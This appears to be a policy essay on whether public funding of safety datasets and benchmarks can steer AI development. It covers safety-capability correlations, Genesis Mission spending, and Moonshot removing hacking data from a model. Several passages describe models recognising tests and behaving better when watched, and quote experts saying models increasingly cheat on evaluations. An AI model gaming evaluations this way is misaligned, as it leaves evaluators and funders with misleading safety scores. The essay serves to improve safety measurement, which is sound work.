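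Correlations are also less reliable when they cover few models. If two rankings of $n$ models are unrelated, their correlation will fall within about $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-1}$ in 95% of cases. For ten models the limit is 0.65, the figure given in *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents. For the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* it is 0.39, so most of the correlations that the study calls low could be zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because eight of those models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5. In Wang and colleagues' work, two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

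The most serious limitation for a funder is that a correlation across existing models reflects how developers have trained models so far, and does not show what a new dataset would do. In one test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the conference version of *Safetywashing* gives a correlation with ability of −0.25 for base models and +0.55 for chat models. Training had apparently changed the relationship, so that more capable models became more likely to refuse. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers look for training methods that make safety rise with ability. But a dataset for a property that has no correlation with ability today could also teach models skills that make them more capable.

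### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose two models misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and in 2% of those they recognise as tests. The weaker model recognises 10% of the tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%. The stronger model recognises 90%, so its measured rate is 3.8%. It looks almost five times safer, though the two would misbehave equally often in real use.

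Recognising tests is itself an ability, so it can make safety scores correlate with capabilities even when safety in real use does not. It could also hide a negative correlation, if more capable models behave worse in real use but are better at spotting tests. The method in *Safetywashing* cannot detect either effect because it uses only the scores. Sequestering test data prevents contamination but does not solve this problem, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before. Wang and colleagues used fictional blackmail scenarios, so test recognition could have affected their results.

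A sponsor can at least vary how obvious the danger is in a test. *PropensityBench* compared how models behaved when their tools had harmful names and when the names were harmless. If a model behaves well only when the danger is obvious, its good score is weak evidence of how it will behave when the danger is harder to spot. Records of real use would be better evidence, but companies hold most of them.

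### A check that a sponsor could run

Funders already accept that a safety gain differs from a gain in general ability. NSF (2023) told applicants to its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program that safety requires more than better accuracy, efficiency and scalability. The announcement for SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the contest drew nearly a hundred entries and awarded $250,000 from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences to eight winners. The center ran the contest, and several of the researchers behind *Safetywashing* work there.

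One of SafeBench's three first prizes went to Cybench, which measures how well language models can hack. Such a test helps track a danger, but training a model to score higher on it would increase that danger. A sponsor therefore has to state whether a higher or lower score counts as an improvement, and whether it wants developers to train for the test at all.

Before paying for a full dataset, a sponsor could commission a small pilot version and check it in four steps:

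1. Score some useless systems, such as one that refuses every request. R-Judge asks models whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69 on its main metric, above five of 21 real models. *RSI Arena* describes a base model that did well on two safety tests because it seldom answered coherently.
2. Repeat the test on the same models to see how much of the variation is noise.
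3. Calculate the capabilities correlation on at least 45 models from many developers, which is about the number needed to distinguish 0.3 from zero. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so a sponsor would need to run only the new test. Their whole study took about 1,050 hours on one type of advanced chip, or six weeks on a single chip, not counting the closed models.
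4. Compare the results with other tests of the same property and with a test of the opposite fault. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a sponsor should measure both.

A high correlation at the third step should not automatically rule out a project, but the applicant should then have to explain why the problem would persist in more capable models.

Once the dataset exists, the sponsor can have researchers train one copy of each of several models on the new data and another on the same amount of ordinary data, then test both on withheld examples. Suppose a model starts with 60 points for safety and 50 for ability. The copy trained on the new data reaches 75 and 51, and the copy trained on ordinary data reaches 64 and 55. The new data has then led to a safety score 11 points higher than ordinary data did, and an ability score 4 points lower. If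 the copy trained on the new data had reached 66 and 56 instead, the sponsor would have paid mainly for a more capable model.

A sponsor that funds only a test can still require competitors to apply their methods to the same model. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular, but a sponsor can enforce them by refusing to pay competitors who break them. The sponsor should also avoid rewarding small differences in score. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different tests and scoring methods, and the models in the middle changed places most.

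The sponsor should recalculate the correlation every year or so with new models. If it rises, a good training method may have spread, and the money may be more useful elsewhere. But contamination would also raise it, as would models getting better at recognizing the test, so the sponsor should test the models on unfamiliar scenarios before it stops funding the work.

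## Whether public datasets can still redirect AI development

A public agency that has found a good safety dataset still has to get AI companies to use it. DARPA's speech collections mattered partly because even large companies in the early 1990s could not easily afford to collect their own. Today's leading AI companies can afford almost any data that is for sale. Public datasets are therefore most likely to influence these companies when they contain data the companies cannot buy or see no reason to buy.

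### Public and private spending

The best-known current program is the Genesis Mission, a US effort to speed up science with AI. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) puts it at $5 billion across several agencies. Only part of that pays for data, and individual datasets and challenges get far less.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Twelve larger Genesis projects, October 2026 | $159 million in total |
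| AI Cyber Challenge prizes, 2023 to 2025 | $29.5 million |
| Each AI Forge project | $750,000 to $3 million |
| Companies' contributions to the Genesis consortium, October 2026 | $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits |

Companies seldom publish what they spend on data, expert labelling or training environments, which are simulated tasks on which models practise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that hardly any law requires them to disclose what data they train on or how they allocate their computing power. A full comparison is therefore impossible, but the known figures are large. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The deal also brought Scale AI's founder to Meta, so the price only roughly indicates how much Meta values data.

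*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the $2.4 billion in the table came from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Computing credits probably cost a company less than their face value, but the contributions were still worth about 15 times as much as the twelve project awards the government announced the same day.

Companies also train models on many subjects at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the Chinese company's latest model across "hundreds of downstream domains" with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

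A government can still outspend companies on a narrow subject because companies spread their money across many subjects. If a company spent $1 billion a year on data, divided evenly among 300 subjects, each would get about $3.3 million, a quarter of the average $13 million for one of the twelve Genesis projects. Companies actually spend unevenly, so a government could not outspend them on programming, but it might easily do so on RNA or regional accents.

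### What governments have that companies lack

Some data exists only because a state collected it. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, give the example of Britain's National Health Service. They suggest that the government find out where AI for medical diagnosis falls short, create or open up health data that would help, and hold competitions to attract developers, all with care over privacy. The Chinese police contracts suggest that companies could make good use of such data.

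Governments also hold classified information about attacks and weaknesses that would be expensive to buy on the open market. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI, was asked for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have had to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each flaw would become useless for testing once someone fixed it. An intelligence agency may already know of such flaws, but it could use them in a test only by keeping them from the people who could repair the software.

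This advantage may not last. One leading AI company told EquiStamp's founder that its model could simply find new flaws by itself.

Secure test sites are harder for a company to replace. AI companies own far more computers than most agencies, but they are unlikely to let rivals or spies attack those computers for practice. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to try to defeat the security of a pilot data centre. The agencies could use methods they would never share with a company.

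Governments' last advantage is purchasing power. They buy medicines, weapons and software on a huge scale, and can promise to buy a product before it exists. IFP suggests such a promise for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, because nobody knows which virus will cause the next pandemic and ordinary customers will not pay in advance.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is an attempt to use most of these advantages together. The order told the Department of Energy to combine open data, data from federally funded research and proprietary data on a single platform, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). The plan, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, is to use federal data to train large scientific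 models and to create AI agents that test hypotheses. The program can also draw on the government's production plants and national security sites, according to Nextgov's *White House launches Genesis Mission to spur AI with federal assets* (2025).

The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). In one, a clear case of steering AI development through data, a team led by the University of California San Diego will make the database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI models can learn from it. RNA is a relative of DNA that helps cells use their genetic instructions. The team hopes the models will help people engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

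Other projects would probably have gone ahead in some form without the program. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company that wants to sell fusion power, leads a project to build a detailed simulation of SPARC, its device for demonstrating fusion power. The company already has good reasons to simulate its machine. Another project will build a shared system for running particle accelerators, but the commercial market for that system is much smaller.

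The program's overall goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That is a general speed-up, and scientific productivity has no standard measure. The department selects projects from applications, as with ordinary grants, so their results will probably be hard to compare in the way NIST compared speech recognisers.

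It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that the order set no budget and came amid deep cuts to federal research grants. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads the program, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department has continued to fund other science, including $96 million for early-career researchers. If the government cut experiments to pay for AI, it would have less new data to train AI on later.

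The Institute for Law & AI sees the order as a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, particularly in biotechnology. Modernising it would be easiest before the new biological datasets are finished.

### Proposals for using the lever deliberately

Whittlestone and Clark want governments to track AI continuously, as they track inflation. Officials would survey existing datasets to see who is missing, then pay for data to fill the gaps. For example, they could collect recordings of regional accents to test whether speech recognisers work for everyone. Published rankings would give companies a reason to improve, and competitions would attract researchers.

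The measurements would also help the government decide what to fund. ImageNet has a harder variant made of natural images that fool current systems. If scores rose by ten points on ordinary ImageNet but only two on the harder version, accuracy would be improving faster than robustness, and the government could fund work on robustness. Similarly, if research on AI for cyberattacks surged, the government could put more money into defence.

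Whittlestone and Clark warn that a measurement office could become cut off from policymakers, so they recommend starting with small projects that a particular department has requested. They also expected governments to learn enough from published papers and products on sale, and did not foresee that this would become a weakness. IFP reports that companies now disclose much less about how they build models than they did in 2020, and that they use some of their most capable systems only internally.

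*AI Tools for Existential Security* is more selective about which abilities to speed up. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, favour AI for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation, safety research and spotting new diseases. They want the data for these uses to be ready in advance, so that each tool can be built as soon as general AI progress allows. They suggest collecting known mistakes in decision-making to train systems that help people avoid them. They also suggest saving researchers' working notes and conversations, because a model trained only on finished papers gets no examples of how the work was done.

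They also want good metrics, because developers aim for them and can train models against automatic scores. Where data is the bottleneck, they suggest that a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting the data directly. They write mainly for people who work on existential risk rather than for governments, and they stress that anyone can speed up a useful tool without the agreement usually needed to delay a dangerous one. They admit that some of the tools could do harm, since software that helps people coordinate could also help a small group take and keep power.

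The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related proposal for governments in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which he describes as work in progress. An international project would have sole control over the largest training runs aimed at the most dangerous abilities, above all the automation of AI research. Companies could still develop everything else, and governments would encourage the most helpful abilities with grants, prizes and advance market commitments, or build them directly. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to pay for access to an AI system if it reaches a certain standard, perhaps a score on a benchmark.

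The size of the promise matters. Suppose a tool costs $C$ to develop, has a probability $p$ of reaching the standard, and would earn $R$ from ordinary customers if it did. If a failed tool earns nothing, a company that cares only about the average outcome needs a commitment of at least

$$A \geq \frac{C}{p} - R.$$

Suppose a tool costs $30 million to develop, has a 60% chance of working, and would bring in $20 million in ordinary sales if it works. The government would have to promise to buy another $30 million worth for the company to break even. If ordinary sales were worth $50 million or more, the company would build the tool without the promise. Unlike a grant, the commitment costs the government nothing if the tool fails. But the government has to write the standard before anyone has built the tool, so it could have to buy a useless tool if the benchmark is poor.

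IFP's plan from 2026 is the most detailed. It responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI research if necessary. Companies or countries would hesitate to sign an agreement to slow down without a way to check that the others were keeping it. IFP estimates that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world are working on the technology for these checks.

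IFP therefore recommends public research, shared computers for testing, and prizes. DARPA would pay for working prototypes and the National Science Foundation for the underlying science. As a precedent, DARPA ran Project Vela to detect secret Soviet nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban treaty. IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, about half the value of the twelve Genesis awards.

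### What Moonshot gained by leaving data out

All these proposals assume that data can shift one ability more than the others. Moonshot tested this in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that an earlier version's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with attacks in a test of that version, K3, by the British and American AI institutes. Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a free model, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, though Moonshot did not give that as its reason.

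*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment. Moonshot noticed that the model became better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then gave two versions of the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To succeed, a model had to take control of the program within three attempts.

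| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek's model come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If the attempts were independent, an attack that needs five separate flaws, each as hard as those in the test, would succeed about 61% of the time before the removal and 35% after. That would slow an attacker down, but the released model still kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3, which suggests that most of the gain came from learning to program and to work through long tasks.

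The experiment probably understates what a thorough removal could do, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further on the missing material, which MacAskill names as one of the main risks of his proposal.

How much a public sponsor can achieve with a new dataset depends on whether general training data already covers the subject. That data already includes a great deal of software, so a dataset about software attacks made only a moderate difference. Models cannot work out thousands of unmeasured RNA structures from text on the internet, so new data there could matter far more, as it did for AlphaFold.

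### Whether companies would do it anyway

Public money adds little if a company would soon have built the same thing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, and they think the gain may be only weeks or months for products that are obviously profitable or fashionable. But money and talent take time to reach every opportunity, so they think less profitable or less obvious tools could arrive many months or even years sooner.

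A few months can matter when AI is improving quickly. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, a defence that arrives six months late faces models more than twice as capable.

The reply is convincing for technology with no obvious customer, such as ways to check an agreement that nobody has signed. It is much weaker for software security, where general models overtook the AI Cyber Challenge within a year and companies now sell defensive tools. Before committing money, a sponsor could ask several companies what they plan to build and fund only what none of them mentions. Companies might hide their plans to get a subsidy, so the sponsor should also look at what they are hiring people to do.

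### Spillover into dangerous abilities

Kimi's hacking skills show that a model can gain an ability from data collected for another purpose. A dataset meant for defence could likewise make models better at attacks, or more capable in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a sponsor should prefer metrics with little such spillover, but that some is acceptable if the intended ability gains more.

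How much spillover is acceptable depends on how far defence is behind. Suppose a defence would arrive six months after the danger it guards against, and a dataset brings the defence forward by eight months. If spillover from the dataset also brings the danger forward by three months, the gap closes by five months and the defence still arrives a month late. If spillover brings the danger forward by only one month, the defence arrives a month early.

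A sponsor can estimate spillover beforehand by checking how closely scores on the planned test correlate with general ability, and afterwards by training models with and without the new data. It can also restrict who gets the data. IFP recommends trials of tiered access for the small part of the data on dangerous viruses and bacteria that would most help an attacker. IFP also hopes that companies will eventually be able to prove, without revealing their training data, that it excludes this material.

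Restricting access to a dataset can reduce its influence. The Protein Data Bank owed much of its influence to being open to everyone. The benefits of openness probably outweigh the risk for most scientific data, but data on how to make a virus more dangerous is an obvious exception.

### Properties that nobody can score well

Tests of AI models are becoming less useful even for hacking, where success is fairly easy to define. "There is a crisis in benchmarking," Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios. Many models now get high scores on routine security tests, perhaps because their developers trained them on those tests. Lawrence Chan, who used to evaluate models at the nonprofit METR, added that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them. Honesty and good judgement are even harder to measure, and DARPA's and IARPA's safety programs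 had their clearest results on small systems with planted faults.

Whittlestone and Clark reply that governments can fund new metrics before they fund work to improve scores. This has worked for some properties. For example, NIST's measurements of how face recognition errors differ between groups gave at least some companies a reason to reduce those differences. But a new metric takes time to develop, and funding doesn't guarantee a good one. Amazon held a yearly contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017, and Whittlestone and Clark believe it ended because progress was slower than the company had hoped.

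IFP suggests a contest without a fixed test. Teams would receive small computing clusters, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. The test would get harder as the cheats improved. This suits security, where there is a real opponent, but it's hard to see how a similar contest would work for good advice.

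The difficulty is worse for public agencies than for companies. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and IFP notes that the resulting gains may not carry over to messier work. Companies are likely to do the easily checked subjects first, so the neglected subjects left for a public sponsor will often be the hardest to score, and the sponsor may have to pay experts to judge each answer.

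### What the agencies themselves want

Even if governments can steer AI, they may not steer it toward safety. The first Genesis projects were meant to speed up breakthroughs in energy, discovery science and national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). IARPA wanted to recognise faces in a crowd, and Chinese police wanted to control protests. Even Whittlestone and Clark propose some projects meant to make a country's AI industry more competitive.

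Military and protective aims sometimes coincide, as when Project Vela, a defence program, made an arms control treaty easier to trust. Whittlestone and Clark argue that if governments do not measure AI, companies will pay for measurements that serve their own interests. If, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue, anyone can build these tools, a charity could pay for a dataset that no agency wants. IFP asks philanthropists to fund prizes that a government body would run.

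These replies show that protective programs are possible, but not that agencies will choose them. Agencies budget for their missions, and the Department of Energy's mission does not obviously include forecasting for the public or improving negotiation between rivals. Safety work would be more secure in an agency whose main job is safety, which is perhaps the best reason to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money.

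### A hypothetical program

Suppose the center wants a way to tell, from electricity use alone, whether a data center is training a new AI model or serving customers with an old one. Two countries that had agreed to limit training could then check on each other without seeing any trade secrets. IFP lists this kind of problem as suitable for an early prize. The rest of the design here is illustrative.

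The sponsor could choose the wrong task. Negotiators might care about something that electricity use cannot reveal, such as whether a model is doing research on its successor. The center should therefore ask diplomats and AI companies what they would need to know. It should also ask whether the tool would help spies learn about a rival's business, because companies would refuse a tool that did.

Next, the center needs labelled examples, which it could get by running known jobs on public computers and recording the power they draw. Few universities could afford this, since IFP estimates that a single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal cluster for such work costs tens of millions. The data may also not resemble real use, because companies run much larger jobs on newer chips, and a detector trained on last year's machines could fail on next year's. The center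 would have to persuade companies to contribute some recordings and then keep collecting more.

The metric has to account for cheating, since a country could disguise training by running meaningless calculations alongside it. A team acting as the cheating country could try to complete 1,000 hours of forbidden training. If the detector catches the team after 150 hours, the team has completed 15% of the training. A lower percentage means a better detector.

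False alarms could make the tool useless even if that score were excellent. An agreement covering 200 data centres involves 73,000 days of operation a year, so limiting false accusations to one a year would require an error rate of one in 73,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 219,000 days of honest operation without a false alarm, or 30 years with 20 test clusters. Before announcing a prize, the sponsor should change the task so that an alarm leads to a closer inspection rather than an accusation. The detector could then raise many more false alarms and still be useful.

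For the contest, the center could publish part of the data, keep the rest secret and offer a modest prize open to anyone. The best teams would then get money and access to the clusters for a second round against teams that try to cheat. If the software is hard to submit, outsiders may stay away, as many did from TrojAI. The cheating teams may also be less skilled than a government's, so intelligence staff should attack the winning system as well.

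A program like this would be most likely to fail at adoption. The AI Cyber Challenge produced working systems that hardly anyone outside the original teams could run. To avoid this, the center could require entries to work on ordinary equipment and could promise in advance to install the winner in government data centres. The government could then require companies that sell it computing to install the system as a condition of their contracts. This would provide records of false alarms from real use and a paying customer while diplomatic talks continued.

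The whole program could easily take four years if each stage waited for the one before. The center could save perhaps a year or two by collecting data while it consulted negotiators and by starting the first installation during the contest, though it might then have to replace some equipment. It could not make other countries accept the sensors. If none did, the government could reliably monitor only its own data centres, and it would have been cheaper to ask their operators for the information.
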